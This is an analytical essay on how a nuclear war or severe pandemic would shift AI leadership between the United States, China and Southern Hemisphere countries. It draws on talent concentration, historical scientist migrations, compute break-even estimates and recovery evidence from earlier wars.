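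Stanford HAI also counted about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China. About 78% of them live in NATO countries. The United States has about 220,500, India 50,500, Germany 48,500, the United Kingdom 34,400 and Canada 31,500. The figures for individual countries are rough. South Korea's, about 6,000, looks much too low for the country with the most AI patents per person.

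AI engineers in the United States are concentrated in a few cities. The investment firm SignalFire found 35% of them in Silicon Valley and 23% in Seattle, according to GeekWire. CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) counts a much wider group, all technology workers with AI skills, and places 37% of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C. combined. By SignalFire's count, an attack that killed half the people in Silicon Valley and Seattle would kill 29% of the country's AI engineers. Seattle is also about 30 kilometres from the Pacific base for American missile submarines, a likely target even for an enemy trying to spare cities.

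*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined every paper accepted for the same NeurIPS meeting and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. A war between the United States and China could destroy all three.

Chip engineers are even more geographically concentrated. TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. TSMC lists nine fabs in Taiwan, including its four largest, and only a few abroad, so most of its engineers presumably live on the island.

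### What a country loses with its scientists

Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in Germany, and later in Austria. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people but few buildings, and others the reverse, so Waldinger could separate the two effects.

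A department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ from one another) when it lost 10% of its scientists, but by only 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

Waldinger's study may not show that people matter more than chips, because it covered buildings and basic equipment that a university could buy again, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital*. Specialised equipment is harder to replace. Research at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition on 111 sudden losses at research institutions found that the affected scientists published considerably less afterwards, and that other scientists cited their work less.

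AI chips are easy to buy in 2026, at least for a rich American company, but they would be almost impossible to replace if the fabs in Taiwan were destroyed. Waldinger's result probably holds for a pandemic, because the fabs could reopen afterward. But in a nuclear war between the United States and China, the loss of chips could last as long as the loss of people.

### What the host gains

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured the effect on American chemistry by comparing patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so the economists also looked at the fields where the dismissed chemists had worked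 before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

Most of the gain came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted into their fields. The gain lasted into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The study leaves out the émigré physicists, some of whom worked on the atomic bomb. The Cato Institute's *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* explains that much of the physicists' work was secret and that they seldom patented it. That makes them a closer match for researchers at frontier AI developers, but nobody has a comparable estimate of what they added.

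A later migration benefited its hosts much less. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied what happened when Soviet mathematicians became free to leave. More than 1,000 emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to the NBER. American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

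The most likely explanation for the difference is that American universities had a fairly fixed number of posts for mathematicians, whereas American chemistry had room to expand. AI researchers compete for compute as well as posts. The formula Tadepalli used for software progress gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so a host that doubled its researchers and kept the same compute would make software progress about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). A host with idle chips would gain more. Without them, each researcher would have half as much compute as before, and some of the host's own researchers would probably lose out, as the American mathematicians did.

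### Those who stay behind

A country can also keep its scientists working where they are, sometimes very cheaply. Soviet science lost most of its public funding around the time Soviet nuclear guards stopped getting paid. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studies an emergency programme in which the financier George Soros funded grants of about $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists, some $14 million in total.

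A formula determined who was eligible, so Ganguli could compare scientists just above the cutoff with similar scientists just below it. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them much more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted for years. Ganguli attributes the large return to how little other money there was. After a nuclear war, $500 might buy nothing, so an equivalent grant would have to include food, heating and a reliable connection to a working data centre. In a pandemic that left chips intact but bankrupted employers, grants could work much as they did in Russia.

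The war in Ukraine gives a more recent measure of how many scientists leave. Greenfield, in *Study raises fears of a 'lost generation' of scientists*, reports that Gaétan de Rassenfosse and two co-authors found that 18.5% of Ukraine's scientists had left the country since February 2022, and that 17% of those had given up science. Of the scientists who stayed, 15% had given it up. Out of every 100 pre-war scientists, about 69 were still doing science in Ukraine, 15 were doing it abroad and 15 had stopped.

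These losses had a fairly small effect on output at first. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2024) found that Ukrainian scientists' papers fell by about 10%, although the war had physically damaged 22% of the top universities. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Papers can take years to appear, so some of the loss may not have shown yet.

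Ukrainian scientists had unusually good chances to leave, because they could reach rich, peaceful, welcoming neighbours by road and rail. The main obstacle was Ukraine's martial law, which generally forbids men aged 18 to 60 to leave. As a result, nearly all the researchers who had left were women in a survey described by Social Science Space's *Ukrainian Science Is Struggling, Threatening Long-Term Economic Recovery* (2023). About 72% of American AI authors and inventors are men, so a similar rule would keep most of them in the United States. A government that thought AI vital to its recovery might forbid women to leave too.

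### Recruitment by the victors

After the Second World War, the winners sought out German scientists. The American programme, Operation Paperclip, aimed both to use the Germans' knowledge and to keep it from the Soviet Union. Paperclip and its successors had brought at least 1,600 scientists and dependants to the United States by the early 1970s, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for an official inquiry.

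American policy excluded "ardent Nazis", but the officer in charge of the programme pressed the government to overlook most Nazi memberships, arguing that the Russians would otherwise get the scientists. The quality of the recruits fell quickly. In 1951 the head of the Air Force's medical school wrote that some of the first group had been very valuable, but the group that arrived in 1949 was less able. Similarly, a country that recruited AI researchers in the first months after a war would probably get the best of them.

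Some people opposed taking in German scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, advised against giving foreign physicists any access to it because secrecy "would get out of control". AI developers would have the same worry about keeping their model weights secret. A cautious host might take in foreign researchers but keep them away from its best models, which would waste much of the researchers' knowledge.

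The Soviet Union took German specialists by force. In the early hours of 22 October 1946, soldiers and secret police rounded up more than 2,500 of them in the Soviet zone of Germany and put them on trains east, along with some 4,000 relatives. The rocket engineers among them helped the Soviets copy the German V-2 missile much faster than they could have alone. After 1947, though, the Soviets made little use of these engineers and had their own design the later rockets.

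This precedent applies better to China than to a small country. Engineers captured or hired from an American developer could explain within a few months how to prepare the data and keep a training run stable, and China has plenty of researchers to continue the work. A country with few researchers of its own would need the foreign engineers to stay and cooperate for years, which is hard to achieve by force.

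Both programmes also relied on armies that already occupied Germany. An occupation of the United States after a nuclear war is hard to imagine, so foreign governments would have to rely on volunteers or bargains with whatever regional authorities controlled the places where researchers lived.

### Who could move, and to which country

Researchers could move only if a safe country with money let them in and they had transport and permission to leave. If half of a country's researchers survived, half of the survivors wanted to leave, half of those could get out and half of those found a post abroad, only about 6% of the original number would end up working in another country. That would still be a lot of people for a small host, since 6% of American AI authors and inventors is nearly 14,000, about as many as Australia has now.

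The NATO–Russia case would give China its best chance to recruit. China already offers returning researchers over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing, and 28% of the Chinese NeurIPS authors who took graduate degrees abroad have returned. Many more would go home if San Francisco were in ruins and they could find a flight or a ship. Chinese-trained people in American institutions make up about 11% of all NeurIPS authors (35% of 32%), so if a third of them returned, China's share would rise from 37% to roughly 41%. The damage to American research would improve China's relative position far more than the returning researchers would.

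Researchers without ties to China might prefer India, the Gulf states or the Southern Hemisphere, though few of those places have many chips. Soot could ruin China's harvests and make the country a poor refuge by the second year. The most valuable refugees from Europe might be the ASML engineers who service TSMC's lithography machines. Taiwan and China would both have reason to make them very generous offers.

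In the US–China case, Canada would be the easiest refuge for Americans, because they could drive there. It has a large AI workforce, 60% of it in Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver, but its power grid is closely connected to the American one and it would be exposed to American fallout. Europe would be safer, and the ten European countries in Stanford HAI's count together have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors. But Europe has only about 6% of the world's compute, and the United States has roughly nine times as much compute per AI author. Like American mathematics, Europe could easily end up with more good researchers than it had resources for, in this case chips.

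The United States and China employ 69% of the NeurIPS authors, so the other 31% would become much more important even if nobody moved. Chip engineers from Taiwan would have fewer places to go than AI researchers, because a process engineer is of little use without a fab. Most would do best in South Korea or Japan, if they could leave Taiwan during the fighting and those countries could feed them.

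A pandemic would leave most researchers wherever they were when the borders closed. The countries that protected themselves best would also be the hardest to enter, at least at first, but they could make exceptions. A country with room to quarantine 500 people at a time, for two weeks each, could admit 13,000 a year, enough for several thousand researchers with their families. Many researchers would have little need to move, since they can do much of their work from home if the networks keep running.

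Long border closures would slowly hurt countries that import their talent. MIT Technology Review (2024) suggests that border restrictions during COVID-19, along with hostile questioning of Chinese students at the American border, may have kept Chinese AI experts away. The share of the most elite AI researchers working in the United States fell from almost three fifths in 2019 to two fifths in 2022. China's own growth must explain part of that fall, and nobody has measured how much the closures contributed. In a pandemic lasting several years, China would likewise keep its graduates, and the United States would lose new arrivals it relies on.

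### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

An actor with a strong model and enough chips might not need many refugee researchers. Frontier developers did not need many people even before AI systems did part of the research. The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, including marketing and design staff. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised American developers in January 2025, had a degree from outside China.

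Running automated researchers would also take fairly few chips. An actor with 10,000 H100s could run about 60 copies of a model with a trillion weights on a tenth of them. Each copy can work on dozens of tasks at once, so they could try out thousands of small code changes in parallel. Testing those changes in training runs would use most of the other chips.

How much this would help depends on whether the AI can work without people to direct it. Suppose a developer loses 90% of its researchers but keeps all its compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, its research would slow to 28% of its old speed (0.1^0.55) if it had used no AI. If AI had been doing half the work and could continue without direction, research would run at 72% of its old speed. But if each researcher can direct only a fixed amount of AI work, 90% of the AI work would stop too, and the speed would again be 28%.

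The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how far chips and AI models could make up for a shortage of people. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its growing research compute. This suggests that an actor with plenty of chips could manage with fewer people than one might think, but also that automated researchers have not been the main cause of the acceleration so far. Current models could probably also trace many of the hardware faults that took Salpekar and colleagues hours or days to find, though someone would still have to check the result and replace the faulty part.

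AI will probably replace people who design and test models sooner than people who work with machines, because a model can rewrite training code but can't realign the mirrors in a lithography machine or replace a pump in a data centre. A host that already had a strong model and could take only a few hundred refugees might do better to choose chip engineers and technicians over AI researchers.

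## Whether the United States or China would recover faster

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, has given the most direct argument that China would lead AI after a nuclear war. He was replying online to Vasco Grilo, who had calculated that nuclear war had almost no chance of causing human extinction. Shulman agreed that direct extinction was the wrong focus, but thought Grilo had left out most of the danger. He argued that a war with Russia could largely destroy the NATO economies and their chip supply, leaving China to dominate the world and advanced AI production. He thought this would greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship in which one ruler's values override everyone else's.

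The argument holds only if China stays out of the war and manages without Western suppliers, and the United States recovers too slowly to catch up. It does not depend on a severe nuclear winter, and a very large amount of soot would undermine it because China's harvests would fail too.

Grilo doubted that China would be left alone, suggesting that the United States might attack it to remain the leading power. The first unified American plan for nuclear war, completed in 1960, did include strikes on China even if only the Soviet Union was fighting. China had no nuclear weapons then but now has about 600 warheads, so a president whose country was already under Russian attack would be inviting a second attack to protect a lead that was mostly gone. That makes an American strike on China unlikely, though possible. Such a strike would leave both countries worse off than in the US–China case.

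Grilo also pointed out that hardly anyone has studied how much it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy builds powerful AI first. He wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule this century were below one in 100 million. That figure is hard to defend given the forecasts he used elsewhere, which put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 1.3% a year and the chance that such a war involves more than 1,000 explosions at 11%. Together, they imply a 0.14% chance of a war that large each year, or about 10% by 2100. For his figure to be right, the chance of such a war leading to permanent rule would have to be below one in 10 million.

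Shulman conceded in a later comment, *Nearterm extinction risk from AI is wildly closer to total AI x-risk*, that journals have published little on AI built by dictatorships. He still did not consider permanent rule a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led. Grilo answered that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism probably involves no catastrophe. Grilo may be right, but his point is about which risks deserve money, and China could still lead after a war.

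### How much compute the United States would have to lose

Let U and C be the American and Chinese shares of world compute before the catastrophe. China then leads in surviving compute if

American surviving fraction ÷ Chinese surviving fraction < C ÷ U

With current shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, the United States would match an undamaged China if about 14% (10/72) of its chips still worked. Chips that survived but had no power would not count. If half of America's chips survived and the country could power a quarter of those, 12.5% would be working, and China would be slightly ahead.

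Other estimates of the shares change the break-even considerably. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large systems, gives the United States 75% and China 15%, for a break-even of 20%. Counting compute by owner instead of location lowers the break-even to 7%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Location is the better measure for a nuclear war, however.

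China's true share is more likely above these estimates than below them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little is public. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same raw computing power as an H100, so these could add up to 30% to China's stock and raise the break-even to about 18%.

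In a war between NATO and Russia, China could at first still use nearly all of its compute. Russia has roughly 1,700 long-range warheads deployed, which it would have to divide between the United States and Europe. Grilo cites an estimate that a Russian first strike could destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, equal to 3% of the world's urban land or perhaps a quarter of America's. The blasts would therefore probably not destroy 86% of American compute unless Russia targeted data centres. A long blackout could idle that much, and probably would in the first months.

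But the United States would not need much electricity to get back above the break-even point. Running 14% of the American share of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted would take about 3.4 gigawatts, or 0.7% of the country's average output. Even if the stock has doubled since, the figure would be below 2%. A government that put AI ahead of nearly everything else could probably find that much, provided the power stations and the chips were in the same places. It is unclear whether the government would give AI priority over water pumps and hospitals.

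The break-even would also rise each year that China added chips and the United States did not. The table uses the earlier estimate that China's own factories add 2.4 units of compute a year, where the world's present compute is 100 units. The last column shows the result if China also obtains a fifth of what the world bought last year, nearly all of which was made in Taiwan.

| Years after the war | Break-even with China's own chips only | Break-even with a fifth of recent world output as well |
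|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 17% | 34% |
| 3 | 24% | 74% |
| 5 | 31% | 114% |

If the figure is above 100%, China would lead even if every American chip still worked. Who buys from Taiwan after the war could therefore matter more than how many American data centres survive.

If the United States kept more than 14% of its compute, China could not lead even with all of its own intact. If the United States kept only 5%, China would need to keep 36% of its own to lead. The balance of warheads makes such uneven losses unlikely. The United States has nearly 1,800 deployed warheads, about three times China's whole arsenal, and some of China's cannot reach the American mainland. China's best chance would be to aim a few dozen warheads at the largest American AI sites, but it would have to prioritize them over military bases and cities, and American forces could do the same to Chinese sites.

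Neither country has spread its data centres with a war in mind. The world's largest cluster is in Northern Virginia, close to Washington, though many of the newest AI sites are in rural parts of Texas, Ohio, Tennessee and other states. Since 2022, China's government has steered construction towards eight regional hubs, several of them in the interior, where power is cheap. This moves chips away from the coastal cities, but some of the new sites are also at risk. Horinger, in the Inner Mongolia hub, is about 300 kilometres east of a large field of missile silos and usually downwind of it. Fallout from an attack on the silos could close Horinger even if it were not targeted.

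In the pandemic case, the United States falls behind only if the share of its compute it can run is less than 14% of the share China can run. Sick or absent technicians would hardly cause a gap that large on their own. The American grid would have to fail while China's kept running.

### What each country could rebuild with

An early lead in working chips would not last without food, power and factories. These are approximate figures for 2025.

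| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated (billion kilowatt-hours) | 4,400 | 10,400 |
| Share of world manufacturing | 17% | 28% |
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | 82 | 960 |
| Crude oil produced (million barrels a day) | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| Grain in store before the harvest (million tonnes) | 80 | 400 |

China is estimated to hold far more grain than the United States, but only slightly more per person. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram and 2,000 kilocalories per person per day, the stocks would feed Americans for about 14 months and Chinese for about 16. The Chinese figure is an outside estimate because China keeps the size of its reserves secret, and some of the grain may be old. Once stocks ran out, food supplies would depend on harvests, and with a moderate amount of soot in the atmosphere, far more people would go hungry in China than in the United States. The American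 advantage depends on being able to move food off the farms. Many US missile silos are on the northern plains, and attacks on them would drop fallout across the farm belt just to the east.

Both countries make most of their own nitrogen fertiliser, the United States from natural gas and China largely from coal. Both import most of their potash, another basic fertiliser. The United States gets it mainly from Canada, while China gets much of its supply from Russia and Belarus, so a NATO–Russia war could hurt Chinese farming even in normal weather.

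China has a much clearer advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and its factories make roughly 60% of the world's transformers, which change the voltage of current so that power lines can carry it. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and are built to order. The United States imported about 80% of its new large transformers in 2025, and buyers waited two years or more even in peacetime. After a war with Russia, some of its European suppliers would be gone. An undamaged China could offer to rebuild the American grid and ask for chips, engineers or model weights in return.

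The grid, vehicles and pumps also need chips, though ordinary ones. The United States makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026). James's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (2026) reports that China exported that value of chips in the first half of 2026, at an average of about a dollar each. High memory prices inflated the value, but quantity would matter more for repairs, and China exported something like 177 billion chips in that period. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that Chinese overproduction could drive other makers of basic chips out of business. That would leave the United States with even fewer sources of chips for repairs.

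American fabs also depend on China, which supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and approved second suppliers instead. Reserves would help greatly in the first year or two after a war but little after that.

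China depends on foreign chips even more than the United States does. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimates that China's is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the countries that best withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips gain an advantage. RAND ran an exercise with American officials and industry representatives, who found no good short-term response to such a loss. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the United States would still suffer less than China in a war confined to the area around Taiwan. The comparison assumes a working American economy, so it barely applies to the NATO–Russia case.

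Funding for AI could collapse even without a nuclear attack. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which China takes Taiwan during a wider war and economic pressure ends the American AI boom. China's AI industry then becomes the world's best by 2030. One commenter objects that China sells so much to the United States that a break in trade could cripple AI development in both countries. The objection has some merit, but a government can order its banks to keep lending to AI companies, and the Chinese government has more practice at this than the American government.

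The United States exports more oil and fuel than it imports, while China buys about 70% of its crude abroad. But about half of American refining capacity is on the Gulf Coast, where a few dozen warheads could destroy most of it. China gets more than half of its electricity from coal and mines nearly all of that coal itself, so an oil shortage would stop its lorries and tractors well before its data centres. The war in Iran caused a milder shock of this kind. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of AI compute, though it could slow data centre construction.

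The two governments are harder to compare. American law lists 18 officials who can succeed the president, and each of the 50 states has its own government and National Guard. At least one legitimate authority would almost certainly survive, though several might survive and disagree with each other. China has no public line of succession for the party leader, who holds most of the power, and purges have recently removed many of its top generals. A strike on Beijing could start a struggle for the leadership. But the party has about 100 million members and an office in practically every town, which would help with rationing and repairs. In the NATO–Russia case, only China's government would be intact, so it would not face a succession problem.

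### How countries recovered from earlier wars

Countries have often recovered from bombing faster than people expected. The political scientists A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the great powers' output after the two world wars with their pre-war trends. The losers fell far behind and then caught up with their old trend within about 15 to 20 years, a pattern they called the phoenix factor.

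Bombed cities show the same pattern. Davis and Weinstein (2001), in *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, studied some 300 Japanese cities. American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted, and two thirds of their productive capacity. The bombed cities still regained their former rank by size, in less than 20 years according to Yamada and Yamada's (2021) summary. Government aid to particular places was too small to explain the recovery, and rural areas received more of it per building lost. Hiroshima's centre, which the atomic bomb completely destroyed, recovered within five years. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* found that Japanese cities typically regained even their former industries.

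Vietnam recovered too, after the heaviest bombing campaign in history. Miguel and Roland (2006), in *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, found no robust effect of the bombing on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. They warned that the result might not hold elsewhere. In northern Laos, the most heavily bombed areas were still poorer 40 years later. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic conditions in the parts of Tokyo that burned, decades after the city as a whole had recovered.

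Most of these studies compare bombed places with unbombed places in the same country. About 80% of the Japanese cities in the study were practically untouched and could supply the bombed ones with people, food and materials. The bombing killed about 300,000 people, or 0.4% of Japan's population, so most skilled workers survived even where the factories did not. A nuclear war could easily kill a hundred times that share of a country's population.

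All of these countries also had outside help. Japan received American food and raw materials, then American orders for the Korean War, and then open markets for its exports. West Germany had Marshall Plan aid and prosperous customers. Vietnam had Soviet aid at first, and foreign investment after it opened its economy in 1986. Aid cannot fully explain the recoveries, since Britain received more than twice as much as West Germany under the Marshall Plan and grew more slowly, but recovering without trade would be very hard.

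After a NATO–Russia war, only China's economy would be large enough to help rebuild the United States, and China would have mixed feelings about restoring its main rival. After a US–China war, Europe and Japan might help either country if they had escaped attack and could feed themselves. If either war put heavy soot into the atmosphere, no country would be able to help another.

Even if the phoenix factor worked as well as before, it would not help the United States much. Recovering in 15 to 20 years is quick for a ruined economy, but it is very slow for AI, where the current American lead in models is less than a year. Shulman could therefore be right about who builds the most powerful AI even if Organski and Kugler are right about the long run.

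### The two countries in a pandemic

COVID-19 is the best evidence on how each country handles a pandemic. China sealed off Wuhan in January 2020, closed its borders and used mass testing and compulsory quarantine to keep infections very low for almost three years. American states set their own rules, which varied widely and mostly ended sooner.

The United States had about 1.2 million more deaths than normal between March 2020 and August 2022, or 0.36% of its population. The World Health Organization estimates that China had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. China then dropped its COVID-19 controls in December 2022, and the virus spread through most of the country in weeks. Officials first reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in two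 months (range 0.7 to 4.4 million). That is 0.13% of China's population, and the upper end of the range, 0.31%, is still below the American rate.

China's controls worked until a variant spread too easily for them to contain. The country then suffered because it had left many old people without a full course of vaccine. Chinese companies had produced billions of doses about as early as American ones, but their vaccines were weaker. In Hong Kong, two doses of the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac prevented about 70% of severe cases among people over 60, against 89% for the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. With three doses the two were about equal. The newer mRNA technology behind the Pfizer vaccine can be adapted to a new virus within weeks, and China did not approve an mRNA vaccine of its own until March 2023. America's advantage in this technology has probably shrunk, because its government cancelled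 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

In a much deadlier pandemic, China would probably lose a smaller share of its people in the first year, and the United States might have a good vaccine first. The difference in deaths alone would not change who leads. If the United States lost 20% of its AI researchers and China lost 5%, American research would slow by about 9% relative to Chinese research under Tadepalli's formula for software progress. That would reduce the American speed advantage from Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times to about 1.7 times.

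The greater danger for the United States is an interruption. If the American grid failed for nine months because too few operators came to work, while China kept its power stations staffed by housing crews on site, the United States would lose its entire lead in AI models before its first data centre restarted.

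## Southern Hemisphere and island states

A nuclear war could ruin the United States and China, and enough soot could also ruin Europe, Japan and India. The best-placed survivors would then be countries that play almost no part in AI development today. Researchers who study survival most often name Australia and New Zealand, followed by Argentina, Brazil, southern Africa and a few islands such as Iceland. Most are far from the likely fighting and grow more food than they eat. But they have few AI chips, and it is doubtful whether they could sustain a modern economy without imports.

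### Why they might survive

No country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, and few are likely targets. Soot from a northern war would dim the sun less in the south, and the wide southern oceans would slow the cooling. Even in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia and Argentina could still feed nearly everyone. Little fallout would reach the south. *Nuclear War* (Green, 2022), which updates a government-funded study from 1987, cites estimates that each New Zealander would receive about 2 rem of extra radiation over 50 years, a fifth of the normal background dose.

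*No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 publications on which places could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics and other global catastrophes. Australia came out best overall, and Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand came next for a nuclear winter. Brazil and Argentina have more industry than New Zealand, but also more inequality and a history of political instability. The review relies partly on how often publications name each country and partly on the reviewers' own inferences. Several of the mentions trace back to papers by New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, and Boyd is also one of the reviewers. The review therefore adds less independent support than readers might expect from its size.

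A university student's index divides the world's land into small squares and scores each from one to six on climate, potential crop calories, mining and energy resources, distance to fresh water, and natural hazards. It leaves out politics and institutions. The combined scores show 218 clusters of promising land. Four of the ten largest are in the Southern Hemisphere: the Pampas of Argentina and Uruguay, temperate Australia, South Africa's Highveld, and the Atlantic forest region around the upper Paraná river, mostly in Brazil. New Zealand has only a small cluster, and Iceland scores badly. The index shows where survivors could farm and mine, but it doesn't count the factories and skills already there, which matter more for AI.

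### Two rankings of islands

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson asked which island nations could keep a complex society going after a large loss of sunlight. They reduced each island's normal food production by the crop losses that Xia and colleagues had modelled. Of 38 island nations, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. They then ranked the islands on 13 factors, such as energy, manufacturing, education and political stability, and averaged the ranks.

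| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal food production (kilocalories per person per day) | 12,938 | 9,569 | 11,660 |
| The same with 150 million tonnes of soot | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 |
| Extra people it could then feed | 85 million | 4.2 million | 214,000 |
| Energy produced as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% |
| Manufactured exports (China = 1) | 0.042 | 0.0079 | 0.00057 |
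| Average rank | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

These figures are preliminary, and Boyd and Wilson revised some for the journal without changing their main conclusions. Australia's food figure assumes that production falls by 27%, as in an early version of the crop results, but production rises in the published version. A bigger weakness is that the averaging gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as food, although that share is little evidence of whether the internet would still work after a war.

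*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2019) ranks islands as pandemic refuges by scoring 25 features of their population, location, resources and society. Australia ranks first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, according to RNZ's *How NZ would fare during a world catastrophe*. Boyd and Wilson did not score how quickly each government could close its borders. They suggested that part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might make a better refuge than the whole.

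Death rates during COVID-19 gave the ranking some support. According to Jehn and colleagues, islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. But ships kept bringing them fuel and medicine, which might not happen in a much deadlier pandemic.

### What New Zealand would run out of

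Boyd and Wilson think their earlier work gave too little weight to trade. They think that after a nuclear war, one failure could lead to another until New Zealand was living roughly as people did in the 18th century, even with plenty of food. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not survive such a war with most of its technology and institutions intact.

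In New Zealand, diesel would run short first. The country closed its only refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues) puts normal use at 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and required stocks at about 28 days' supply. Growing enough wheat to feed the whole country and taking it to the mills would need as little as 5.4 million litres a year, or about half a day's normal consumption. Feeding the country on potatoes instead would need 12.3 million litres, and on dairy 38.7 million. If a nuclear war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, lower yields would raise the wheat figure to about 14 million litres. Farmers could replace that fuel with canola oil grown on a few percent of the country's grain land, if somebody built a refinery for it in time.

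The lorries, ships, ambulances and diggers that the rest of the economy depends on use far more fuel. *From Technocracy to Democracy* (Boyd and Wilson, 2026) estimates that stocks would last about 160 days under severe rationing, with fuel going only to essential services. New Zealand had a mild fuel shortage this year when war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Within days, petrol cost three New Zealand dollars a litre and some stations were running out.

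New Zealand would run out of medicines before its machines failed. Green (2024), in *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries*, estimates that most medicine stocks would last three to six months, or two years at best with prompt rationing. *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe* (Wilson, Wood and Boyd, 2025) examined ten widely prescribed medicines, including paracetamol and amoxicillin, and found that New Zealand could make none of them by modern methods, mainly because it doesn't refine petrochemicals. Machines would be hard to maintain because New Zealand imports all its lubricating oil and ball bearings and, according to the University of Otago, can't make many of the spare parts for its farm and food-processing machinery.

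New Zealand's communications have become more fragile since the 1987 study. Green writes that five undersea cables carry almost all of its overseas traffic and that its cloud data is stored in American data centres. Microsoft and Amazon have since opened data centres in Auckland, which helps, but they may still rely on login and control systems in the United States.

Australia would cope better, since it has two oil refineries, large coal and gas fields and a small pharmaceutical industry. But it imports 90% of its medicines and most of its fuel. Brazil and Argentina produce their own oil and have larger factories, so they might do better than either island on fuel and parts, if their governments kept functioning.

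### What they have for AI

None of these countries builds frontier models. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* attributes nearly all the estimated compute used to train such models to the United States and China. *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), which has the best available country figures, lists four AI clusters in Australia with a total of 4,725 H100-equivalents, and nine in Brazil with 1,252. It appears to copy a table that TRG Datacenters, the company behind *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, made from Epoch AI's data.

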